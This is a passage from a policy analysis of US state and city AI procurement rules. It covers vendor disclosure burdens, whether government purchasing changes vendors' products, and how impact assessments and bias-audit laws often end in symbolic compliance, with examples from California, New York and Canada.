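Governments also have different goals for their rules. Connecticut's statute aims to prevent discrimination, while California's and Oregon's rules focus largely on protecting confidential data. Texas has paired its standards with training and had certified 57 AI training programs by May 2026. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analyzed reports from AI committees in 18 states and found that they emphasized benefits over risks, which they discussed briefly and without much detail.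 States can therefore agree on "responsible AI" in general but still have to decide for themselves what to ask a vendor.

### One vendor, five buyers

Suppose the vendor sells the generative version of its claims-screening tool, as a cloud service, to all five governments. Texas treats it as a controlling factor. The vendor then has to prepare about eight documents:

- for San José, an AI FactSheet;
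- for California, the bidder form and documentation of datasets, algorithms and pre-trained models;
- for Texas, a system assessment (unless the agency conducts it) and a state cloud-security certificate;
- for Oregon, a model and system card and an outside security attestation;
- for Connecticut, test results on discrimination, which the agency needs for its own assessment.

Much of the content overlaps. If the vendor completes the FactSheet first, it can compare its answers with California's six questions, the three Texas headings, the eight parts of Oregon's public summary and Connecticut's question about discrimination.

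| Buyer | Items | Copy from the FactSheet | Expand a FactSheet answer | Write from scratch | Agency can answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Oregon | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Connecticut | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

Of the 14 items that need information from the vendor, 12 can start from an existing answer. California's questions on the product's owner, description, uses and intended domain need no new work. Its question about adverse effects needs new work because it covers decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice, but not public benefits. A vendor could therefore answer every part of it without discussing the tool's main risk. For Oregon, the vendor has to write new text on hosting and past changes to the model.

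The count is generous because it assumes the FactSheet contains real test results, which many completed FactSheets lack. It also leaves out negotiating five contracts.

Vendors can meet some demands that seem to conflict. Oregon requires vendors that process confidential data with AI to accept "Zero Data Retention," which means that they store nothing after a session ends, while California wants vendors to provide logs when a system fails. A vendor could not satisfy both with a single setting for all customers, but it can give each customer its own setting or write the logs to storage that the agency controls. Oregon itself requires logs of every request to the model, so it must expect someone other than the AI provider to keep them.

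Publication creates a similar tension. Oregon publishes a summary of test results, while Texas and California keep their assessments confidential. Those protections cover the documents that Texas and California hold, and they don't stop a vendor from giving Oregon its results. But the vendor loses the practical benefit of secrecy, because anyone can read the summary Oregon publishes.

For other demands, the vendor can follow the strictest buyer's rule. Oregon requires notice of a data breach within 24 hours, and a vendor that meets this deadline everywhere will satisfy any buyer that allows longer. Oregon also forbids AI decisions without appropriate human review, so the vendor could build a review step into every version.

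The demands in this example do not truly conflict, because a vendor can obey one buyer without disobeying another. Meeting them all adds expense, but a vendor can do it with more paperwork, more settings or a stricter default. A true conflict arises only over something that a company must do the same way for all its customers. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) gives an example from employment. Since early 2025 the federal government has prohibited contractors' diversity and affirmative-action practices that some states still require, and a firm cannot easily run two hiring policies for one workforce.

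AI purchasing rules could create the same kind of conflict for a vendor that sells one model to all its customers. Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles." *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, had AI contract terms ready to take effect on October 19. California may ask vendors to certify safeguards against harmful bias. If the two governments define bias in opposite ways, the vendor cannot solve the problem by filling out a separate form. California has not yet published a certification, so the conflict is only a possibility.

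### Variety as experiment, variety as burden

The case for different rules is that nobody yet knows which ones work, and a bad rule does less damage in one state than in fifty. In GovTech's *On AI, States Generally Seek Innovation With Protection* (2025), the Council of State Governments recommends that each state choose its own approach, since an AI initiative that succeeds in one state may fail in another. The association of state CIOs likewise says that states wrote their standards to meet their own needs.

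One state's experiment helps other states only if they can see the result. Texas and California keep their completed assessments confidential, so other states cannot learn how often those two caught a faulty tool. Oregon's published summaries will be easier to learn from once they exist, but they will not cover older scoring software, for which other states have the longest record of harm to compare.

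The main argument against varied rules is that each new buyer adds a fixed cost for vendors. Suppose adapting to one more buyer's rules takes 60 hours at $100 an hour, or $6,000. That is 20 percent of a $30,000 contract but 0.2 percent of a $3 million one. A large company can also keep a compliance team that has seen the questions before. Small firms may therefore skip some buyers, leaving those governments with fewer bids, mostly from larger vendors.

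The five-buyer example suggests that this burden is real but that disclosure forms are not the largest part of it. Once a firm has good answers, it can adapt them for other forms. The costs of security audits and legal review are harder to spread over a few small contracts, and a firm without test results has to pay for testing whichever form it fills in. A common form would reduce the cost of disclosure but not the cost of audits, legal review or testing.

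### Approving a product once

Governments have already reduced this kind of duplication for cloud security. Under FedRAMP, a federal program dating from 2011, a cloud service is assessed against NIST's catalog of security controls, and other agencies can reuse the results. StateRAMP, a nonprofit that renamed itself GovRAMP in 2025, offers something similar to state and local governments. Texas created its own program, TX-RAMP, but has accepted FedRAMP and StateRAMP approvals as a route to certification. This is mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's approval instead of repeating the work.

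Oregon already applies the idea to AI by requiring outside certification from vendors that handle confidential data, and it names GovRAMP as an example. In the five-buyer case, one GovRAMP approval might therefore serve both Oregon and Texas, which would cut the vendor's documents from eight to seven.

Extending this to the AI itself would be harder. Cloud security programs work because assessors check a specific list of controls, and a service that encrypts data properly does so for every customer. The NIST AI framework has no such list. Accuracy also depends on the buyer. A model trained on Texas claims may perform badly in Oregon, where the benefit rules and the applicants differ, and a certificate from Texas would not show that. Vendors also update models often, so an approval could soon cover a version no one uses.

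In a workable scheme, states would probably accept one review of a vendor's security, incident procedures and general model behavior, and each buyer would still test the tool on its own cases. The states would need a common minimum standard, or vendors would go to the most lenient reviewer. They would also have to agree on what counts as bias, which Oregon and Texas currently describe differently.

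No reviewers are in place yet. California's new verification organizations could fill the role, but the criteria for them are not due until May 2027. Executive Order N-9-26 also set a deadline of December 1, 2027, for preparatory work that appears to concern the state's registry of AI auditors. Other states could then decide whether to accept Californian reviews. Texas's decision would be more revealing than Oregon's, because Oregon has already borrowed from California's forms.

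## Whether government purchasing changes what vendors sell

Outside reviewers could tell buyers whether a vendor's safeguards work, but they would not give the vendor a reason to improve them. Supporters of AI procurement rules expect sales to provide that reason. *California's AI Transparency Stack* (Hake, 2026) describes California as betting that it can be a demanding buyer and that the rest of the market will reuse the evidence vendors give the state. This is a modest claim, since a vendor can send the same documents to many customers without changing its software. The more ambitious claim is that government demand will lead vendors to build safer products for all their customers.

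### Four premises

The ambitious version needs four things to be true:

1. The buyers who ask for safeguards bring in enough revenue to matter to the vendor.
2. One improved product costs the vendor less than several versions.
3. Buyers can check what the vendor tells them.
4. Refusing costs the vendor more than complying.

Much of this reasoning comes from research on regulation. The political scientist David Vogel introduced the term "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995) to describe how a strict rule in a large market can raise standards elsewhere. California limited car exhaust more tightly than the federal government did. Carmakers had to comply to sell there, and other states and Congress later moved toward California's limits. The law professor Anu Bradford uses "Brussels effect" to describe how companies that must follow a European Union rule in Europe often follow it worldwide,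 even if no other government adopts it, because one product is simpler to make and sell. Bradford expects this only where the market is large, the regulator is capable and the company cannot cheaply make different versions for different regions.

Unlike a regulation, which covers every sale in a government's territory, a purchasing rule covers only what the government itself buys. California's exhaust limits applied to all new cars sold in the state. If they had applied only to cars that state agencies bought, a carmaker could have built a small batch of cleaner cars for those agencies and sold everyone else the old model.

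### The vendor's choice in numbers

A vendor that faces a new demand from some buyers can give up their business, make a special version for them, or upgrade the product for everyone. Let P be the yearly profit from those buyers, S the yearly cost of the special version, and U the yearly cost of the upgrade minus anything other customers would pay for it. The vendor gives up the business if P is smaller than both S and U. Otherwise it chooses the less expensive of the two changes.

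A hypothetical company transcribes meetings and keeps the recordings to train its software. Some governments ask it to delete theirs. Each government brings in $30,000 of profit a year. A special version that deletes governments' recordings would cost $40,000 a year, plus $20,000 for each government, because the company would have to run a separate copy for each one. Deleting every customer's recordings would cost $300,000 a year, because the company would have to buy training data elsewhere.

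| Who asks | P | S | U | Vendor's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 government | $30,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 | Walk away |
| 10 governments | $300,000 | $240,000 | $300,000 | Special version |
| 20 governments | $600,000 | $440,000 | $300,000 | Upgrade for everyone |
| 20 governments, and deletion is a setting that costs $1,000 for each | $600,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 | Special version |
| The same, and private customers would pay $260,000 more for deletion | $600,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | Upgrade for everyone |

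In the original case, the special version becomes profitable once five governments ask for it, and the upgrade becomes cheaper than the special version once fourteen do. If deletion is only a setting, the upgrade doesn't become cheaper until 261 governments ask. Government revenue therefore determines whether the vendor responds. Whether private customers benefit depends on how much it costs to treat governments differently and whether private customers also want the change.

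### How much revenue comes with a request

If states regularly asked for AI safeguards, their contracts should contain them. Kim and Kesari sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah.

| Type of provision | Examples | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Force majeure, indemnification | 77% | 2,900 |
| Transparency | Audit rights, reporting | 5.3% | 200 |
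| Cybersecurity | Encryption, breach notice, access controls | 3.0% | 113 |
| Fairness and accountability | Non-discrimination, bias testing | 2.4% | 90 |

The high share of boilerplate proves little on its own. Contracts for almost anything are mostly boilerplate, and one well-drafted audit right can matter more than thirty clauses on notices and payment. The low counts of fairness and cybersecurity provisions are more informative. There were only roughly 90 fairness provisions across 215 contracts, so more than half the contracts had none. By the same arithmetic, about a hundred or more had no cybersecurity provision, although some may have adopted a state's general security terms by reference.

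Kim and Kesari describe this research as ongoing, and their memo gives totals without explaining how they sorted the provisions. Although the memo mentions thousands of contracts, its percentages come from the 215. The figures are a good reason to doubt that states have been asking for much, but they are imprecise. They may also not reflect new purchases, since many contracts now in force probably predate the GovAI Coalition's 2024 model clauses.

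When a purchase escapes review, as those made on a purchasing card can, the government has no chance to ask the vendor for anything. Johnson and colleagues found that how much escapes review varies by city. In one city, staff sent even donated software through a central review, because a donation still came with a contract. In another, the IT department knew little about what other departments bought below a threshold in the tens of thousands of dollars.

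The money involved is also small for the largest AI companies. In EPIC's 2023 collection of 621 state AI contracts, the median contract was worth about $1 million, and the ten largest vendors together held contracts worth up to $715 million. Spread over the average contract length of seven years, that is about $100 million a year. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). The comparison is rough because EPIC's collection includes few purchases of generative AI and its largest vendors are firms such as Deloitte. States have probably spent much more since. Even so, a leading developer could refuse a state's terms without much effect on its income.

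States and cities have the most influence over small specialist vendors, because a few cities acting together could matter a great deal to such a company. The nine vendor staff whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed all worked for companies with 200 employees or fewer, and several sold products made for public agencies. But many small specialist vendors build on a larger company's model and cannot change how it was trained.

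Cooperative purchasing could give government buyers more leverage over vendors. According to Kim and Kesari, more than four in five contracts in EPIC's collection went through NASPO ValuePoint, the states' purchasing cooperative. If the lead state put a safeguard in a master agreement, a vendor that refused it would risk losing the business of many states at once. But when the lead state asks for no safeguards, the master agreement passes that omission on to the other states that use it.

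### One version or several

Vendors can meet some government demands cheaply with a special version of a product, but others are nearly impossible to meet that way. A vendor can often use an account setting to keep one customer's data out of training or to delete it after each session, as Oregon requires. OpenAI went further and launched a separate government edition of its chatbot, ChatGPT Gov, in January 2025.

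A developer cannot as easily give one state a model with different training data or a different tendency to make things up. It trains a large model at great expense and sells access to everyone, so a change to the model reaches all its customers. These changes would spread furthest, but they cost the most, and only the companies that least need state revenue can make them.

A vendor's preference for a single version can also work against its buyers. Some city staff told Johnson and colleagues that vendors would not let them opt out of new AI features or of having their data used for training. These vendors kept one product for everybody, but on their own terms rather than those of the strictest buyer. A single version may also be impossible if California's certification requirements diverge from federal ones, as Morgan Lewis warns they could.

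### Checking the answers

A vendor has a fourth option, promising a safeguard and not providing it. Suppose the transcription company tells 20 governments that it deletes their recordings but actually keeps them, and that it would lose $600,000 of profit if they found out. If compliance costs $300,000, lying is more profitable unless the chance of discovery is above 50 percent. If compliance is a setting that costs $60,000, that threshold falls to 10 percent. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation would lower both thresholds. Buyers can therefore rely on promises about cheap safeguards with only light checking, but promises about expensive ones need much more checking.

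Current forms give buyers little way to check vendors' claims. Kuehnert and colleagues found that even when a FactSheet reported an evaluation, the vendor had not used a public dataset on which a buyer could repeat the test. One vendor answered the performance question with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time," which does not measure the reports' accuracy.

Several vendors withheld information because they feared that anything they wrote could reach competitors through public records requests. One said of the company's methods, "that's our edge." Others did not have the information. A company that builds on another developer's model often cannot see the training data or licensing terms, so it could not answer questions about them even if a city pressed it.

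But several vendors thought openness helped them, and most of those interviewed favored more rigorous evaluation as a way to stand out. If buyers treated a blank answer as a bad sign, vendors with good results would have a strong reason to publish them. More than half of the FactSheets gave no performance results, which suggests that vendors did not expect to lose sales by leaving them out.

Some buyers could not have used the figures anyway. A privacy manager asked Johnson and colleagues how her office was supposed to know whether a vendor's R-squared, a measure of how closely a model fits the data, was good. Staff in another city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor whether it might give wrong answers. Agencies often rely on general security certifications, which cover how a company runs its systems, not how its model behaves. The certifications California is considering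 under Executive Order N-5-26 would give buyers more statements to take on trust.

Cities can test a system themselves once they have it. After signing a contract for a gunshot detection system, one city wanted to know whether the system still worked. The vendor supplied neither an evaluation nor advice on how to do one, so staff devised their own measures.

### Who can walk away

Johnson and colleagues' interviews also contain the best evidence on bargaining. The researchers spoke to the 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024, when some cities were running their first AI solicitations, so vendors may have become more cooperative since. Some vendors were already cooperative then. One maker of autonomous drones was open about the conditions in which its product was inaccurate, and the city wrote its usage policy to avoid them.

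Staff described many more refusals. Vendors would not disclose whether their training data contained copyrighted material, whether they would train on the city's data, or how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups. They often cited intellectual property, even when asked basic questions on the FactSheet. After signing contracts, some vendors refused to give cities access to data the vendors had collected on city employees or residents.

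Several of these requests would have taken the vendor almost no effort to answer. A company knows whether it trains on customers' data and can say so in one sentence. The vendor refused either because the true answer would have hurt the sale or because it expected to win the contract without answering.

City employees who questioned vendors could not always stop a purchase. One IT director rejected a vendor for calling its performance data proprietary, in a city whose policy required purchases to pass an AI review. In other cities, reviewers could only object, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

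It is even harder for a city to walk away from software it already depends on. Staff found that they could not switch off the AI features in such software. Cities also had to sign contracts before they could use the systems they were buying, and three employees regretted the contract terms only after harm had appeared.

A public failure does not necessarily make a government a tougher buyer. In 2022 Michigan replaced MiDAS, its faulty unemployment system, with one from Deloitte, under a contract expected to cost about $78 million over ten years. According to Kim and Kesari, neither this contract nor the one for MiDAS had meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits.

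States can deter bad conduct more strongly by putting all of a vendor's state business at risk instead of one sale. The law firm Pillsbury considers N-5-26's clause on excluding contractors crucial because a company that fails California's responsibility standards is ineligible for any state contract. But the clause depends on a court finding, so a vendor that declines to answer a questionnaire would risk only that sale.

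### What cities' green-building rules did

No study has yet measured whether AI purchasing rules change what vendors sell to private customers. The best causal evidence on government purchasing comes from construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied California cities that required green design for their own buildings but not for private ones. Most of these cities specified LEED, a rating system run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. The study tested whether private developers then registered more buildings for LEED certification.

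Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and more environmentally minded, so in a simple comparison, demand that already existed would look like an effect of the rules. To reduce this bias, the two economists matched cities on population and on the share of registered cars that were Toyota Priuses, a sign of environmental concern. They then compared 26 cities with a rule to 180 similar cities without one from 2001 to 2008. They excluded the four largest cities, because California had no comparable cities, and seven cities whose rules also covered private construction.

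Cities with a rule gained 2.1 more private LEED registrations for each year the rule had been in force, which Simcoe and Toffel report as a 30 percent increase. That percentage compares the gain from one year under a rule with an average eight-year total of 7.4 registrations. The number of building professionals who passed the LEED exam also rose by 9.2 a year, or 22 percent, though this result was marginally significant.

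The rules also affected neighboring cities. In 80 cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one, private registrations rose by 12 percent and the number of newly accredited professionals by about 10 percent, relative to matched cities. This helps rule out the possibility that the increases came from cities favoring green private projects, for example with faster permits, because a city doesn't control permits in neighboring cities.

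The evidence has weak points. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after adoption, the effect on private registrations was still positive in adopting cities, but it was statistically significant only in neighboring cities. Professionals in those neighboring cities had also begun to earn accreditation faster before the rules took effect, perhaps because a public debate came first. Matching can remove only the differences that researchers have measured.

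Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock in which developers were waiting for architects and contractors who knew the standard, while architects and contractors were waiting for developers to want it. A guaranteed public customer made the training worthwhile. Two other explanations fit the data less well. The rules should have had more effect in greener cities if they mainly made people aware of LEED, and in smaller cities if they mainly lowered suppliers' prices, but neither pattern appeared. In a separate analysis, accredited professionals in an area led to more LEED projects, and more projects led more professionals to seek accreditation.

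The spillover came through people who learned a skill for public projects and then sold it to private clients. The four-premise argument describes a different mechanism, in which vendors upgrade a product for all customers to avoid making two versions. That did not happen here, because a developer can put up one green building and one ordinary building in the same year.

AI has a similar shortage of specialists. Few people will train as AI auditors until buyers demand audits, which buyers cannot do while nobody is able to carry them out. If states start to pay for outside reviews, banks and hospitals may find it easier to buy them too. The other conditions look less favorable.

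| Condition | Green building in California, 2001–2008 | AI sold to states and cities, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's share of demand | Large, with 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction | Large for specialist vendors, small for the main developers |
| Common standard | LEED was becoming dominant | Several forms and frameworks, with no agreed pass mark |
| Outside check | A nonprofit certified buildings | Mostly the vendor's own answers |
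| Gain for private buyers | Rents 3 to 5 percent higher | Unclear, and different for each safeguard |
| Specialists waiting for demand | Architects, engineers and contractors | Auditors and evaluators |

Simcoe and Toffel warned against applying their result where governments buy a small share, private buyers gain little directly, or the standards are already mature. Governments buy only a small share of what the largest AI developers sell, and private buyers may gain little directly, but AI standards are still young. Simcoe and Toffel also did not measure whether the buildings saved energy. A similar rise in AI certificates would be evidence that vendors were buying certificates, but someone would still have to test the products.

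### Vendors that changed their products

Documented cases of a vendor changing an AI product because a state or city asked are rare, and there is no public example of a leading developer changing a model or its model card for that reason. Some staff whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed had negotiated safeguards with vendors, and a privacy specialist told Kuehnert and colleagues about a vendor whose imperfect FactSheet answers led to further work together. Neither study names the products or describes what changed. More cases may exist, since vendors and cities rarely publish their negotiations.

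The best-documented public case is Flock Safety, whose cameras record passing vehicles and their license plates for police. Police in one state could search data from others. 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* recounts how reporters found in 2025 that local officers had run searches on behalf of federal immigration agents, and that a Texas officer had searched nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. Flock then removed some states from its national search.

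Illinois law restricts how police may share license plate reader data. The secretary of state ordered an audit, which found that US Customs and Border Protection had seen Illinois records. Some Illinois suburbs ended their contracts with Flock, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. That August, Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies, according to Denver7's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies among investigation concerns*.

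Flock Safety made a special version of its system for Illinois. The company says that from June 2025 the system blocked any search of Illinois data that appeared to break the state's law, and that it removed 47 agencies from access to that data. A state law and an audit prompted this change, so it is better evidence that regulation changes what vendors sell than that purchasing does.

A year later, on August 13, 2026, Flock Safety announced that by January 1, 2027, all police customers would have to enter a case code before each search and adopt an audit tool that flags unusual searches (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). It also cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven. By an activist group's count, more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions had canceled, suspended or rejected a contract or turned off their cameras since the start of the year.

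Lost customers probably mattered, but the cancellations came to only about 1 percent of the more than 4,000 communities that Denver7 reported had Flock cameras in 2025. Flock was also facing bills in Congress, vandalized cameras and a *Washington Post* report on nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of misusing the system. By the standards of the decision rule, the upgrade cost Flock little, because much of it made existing options compulsory. Police in Savannah, Georgia, had already used one of those options, the voluntary audit function, to discover misuse that led to six firings.

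Critics doubt the changes go far enough. The American Civil Liberties Union called the shorter storage period a possible step in the right direction and the rest "retreads," and a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, objected that police still decide without a warrant whom to search for. Flock also left one of the most disputed questions to its customers. Each police department will choose the types of offense for which outside agencies may search its data, so a city that wants to block immigration searches will have to do so itself.

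## Assessments on paper and in practice

Flock changed its product under pressure from laws, audits, bad publicity and departing customers. Most AI procurement rules apply far less pressure, since they only require an agency or vendor to complete a document. Critics claim these rules produce nothing but the document.

Sociologists call that outcome symbolic compliance, which means meeting a rule's formal demands without changing the conduct that the rule targets. The idea comes from Lauren Edelman's research on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned job discrimination but left employers to work out what compliance involved. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which used a survey of 346 organizations, Edelman argued that employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices, whether or not they hired differently. Edelman later argued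 that judges had come to accept these signs as evidence of fair treatment. Edelman did not consider them all worthless. An employer can open an equal opportunity office for show and still staff it with people who take complaints seriously.

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst made a related argument about AI in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). An impact assessment should make developers consider harms while they can still change the design, and it should leave a record that regulators can learn from. Both aims depend on developers' cooperation, because outsiders don't know enough to fill in the form. But the staff who fill it in have deadlines, and their lawyers may not want damaging findings in writing. Selbst wrote mainly about companies, but a public agency faces similar pressure when its budget expires at the end of the fiscal year or a program is waiting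 for the software.

An AI assessment requirement can therefore fail in three ways. An agency can decide that its system falls outside the rule and skip the assessment. It can complete the form but make the decision it would have made anyway. Or it can give wrong or vague answers because nobody checks them.

### Out of scope

California's inventory law, Assembly Bill 302, covers automated systems that make or assist decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those on housing, employment, health care or criminal justice. For the first inventory, the Department of Technology emailed 204 state agencies and printed this definition on the reporting form. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reports that 198 replied and that none used a high-risk system.

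CalMatters' *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government* (2025) cited ample evidence against this result. The corrections department had already reported using software to predict how people would behave after release. The state's unemployment agency had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020. Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, then asked the state for the data behind the inventory and received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency, as they recount in CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026).

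A year later, three agencies reported six high-risk systems in use, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026). Three of the systems assess people in prison or on parole, two help detect cheating by California State University students, and one flags possible unemployment fraud. CalMatters noted that the prison system had used one of them, COMPAS, for at least a decade, so the first inventory had omitted it.

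The department said it found more systems because it questioned agencies more thoroughly. But it interviewed only the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Six of those agencies then withdrew seven systems, mostly for good reasons. The withdrawn systems included a cybersecurity monitor and a camera system with its automated features switched off. The procedure could therefore correct an agency that reported too much, but it could catch one that wrongly reported no high-risk systems only if that agency came forward.

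Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that are still missing. One has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians, and the other predicts risk among patients in Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people with low incomes. Both researchers oppose relying on transparency to regulate such systems, so they had reason to look for gaps, but their examples are specific enough for the state to answer. The law's wording explains only some omissions. It doesn't mention public benefits or taxes, and the unemployment agency had to add its own category to report its fraud tool, but it does list health care.

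New York State's first inventory, published in December 2025, covered any AI that "directly impacts the public." *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies listed any, for a total of 19 tools. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed its document checker but not the face recognition system it has used since 2010. Two agencies use the threat-monitoring tool Dataminr, but only one listed it. The other, the State Police, doesn't appear in the inventory. Agencies may ask to keep a tool off the public list for safety or privacy reasons, so some of these gaps may be lawful. But the state's technology director told legislators that the list was probably "smaller than it should be."

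The state comptroller had predicted this in April 2025, after an audit of AI in state agencies found "insufficient central guidance and oversight," as quoted in Government Technology. Connecticut's inventory records which systems had an impact assessment, so a reader can count those that did not, but the count misses any system an agency leaves off the list.

### Null compliance

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people, not government purchasing. It matters for purchasing rules because researchers have measured compliance with it, and because, like the inventories, it lets the user of a tool decide whether the rule applies.

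Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use AI hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the tool's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a person's conclusion. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight they say they give its scores.

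Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the law from a job seeker's side in *Null Compliance*. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and candidate notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers then verified the students' findings.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
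|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 95 percent of employers with no posted audit did not necessarily break the law. They may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that their tool is out of scope. They may also have paid for an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption. They emailed the employers to ask, and of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mostly firms that recruit Cornell graduates, so the result may differ for warehouses or shops.

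A longer search found more audits but left the same uncertainty. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 bias audits that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. They included audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Some of that software does no scoring, so the law would not cover it. California's count of zero was also a case of null compliance until the state asked again.

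### Forms that change nothing

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a result but sets no minimum. The main figure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can post the figure, keep using the tool and still comply with the city's law.

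Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers in the Cornell study posted were below 0.8. Employers may have chosen better tools because of the law, but they may also have published only flattering audits. Several auditors told the same research group that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Many of the auditors thought a large share of the tools on the market would fall below 0.8.

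Missing data can also make a published ratio look better than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so women advance at 0.9 times the men's rate. Another 50 applicants do not state their sex, and 10 of them advance. If all 50 were women, 55 of 150 women would have advanced, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that, once they allowed for applicants with unknown sex or race, many audited tools could fall below the four-fifths line.

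Public agencies also record problems without having to act on them. California's state university system still uses Turnitin to detect AI-written essays, though its entry in the state's 2026 inventory notes that studies have found false positives, especially for non-native English writers. The system requires a person to review each flagged essay before any discipline, but the entry doesn't make clear whether the assessment led to this safeguard or it already existed.

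New York's Labor Department completed a risk assessment of Eightfold, a job-matching platform that faces a lawsuit over potentially illegal screening. The department did not tell Zou whether it had taken any extra precautions. A state senator asked the technology director how his office was managing such risks, and he replied that agencies "are responsible for taking the risk."

### Canada's scored questionnaire

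Canada's federal government has tried to tie answers to consequences. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that help make administrative decisions about clients, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The assessment is an online questionnaire. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which works as follows:

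1. At the start of the design phase, the department answers 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for 55 of those points, the system's impact for 52, and the project, system, algorithm and type of decision for the other 62.
2. It answers 41 questions about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77 points.
3. If the safeguards earn at least 80 percent of their maximum, which means 62 points or more, the tool deducts 15 percent from the risk score.
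4. The tool divides the result by 169 to get a percentage, which sets the impact level.
5. The department repeats the assessment before the system goes into use and publishes the final version.

A system with 90 risk points scores 53 percent, which puts it at Level III. Good enough safeguards lower its score to 76.5 points, or 45 percent, which puts it at Level II. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out what each level requires. The table follows the 2023 text, which the government has since amended.

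| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person | A person |
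| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

A system that moves from Level III to Level II may decide cases without a person and no longer needs approval from the head of the department. The scoring can also understate the risk of software that a department buys, because the instructions tell staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. Suppose the system with 90 points comes from a vendor that won't disclose its training data, and the unknown answers lower its score by six points. At 84 points, just under 50 percent, it drops to Level II because the department knows less about it.

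A tool for managing employment insurance files scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The department therefore needed no expert review and did not have to notify claimants. Because the government published the form, outsiders can at least dispute individual answers, which they cannot do with California's confidential risk forms.

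Departments were slow to publish assessments at first. Research Money's early article *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one existed, by the Treasury Board itself. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada told Parliament in *CIMM* (2023) that it had published seven by December 2023. The directive excludes test systems and many older ones, so the share of covered systems with a published assessment is unknown.

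The published record also cannot show how often an assessment stops a project. Departments only have to publish results for systems that go into use, so a project that staff abandon after a bad score may leave no public trace.

### Who checks

The best measure of unchecked paperwork is New York State's audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The state comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditors' independence and the data they used.

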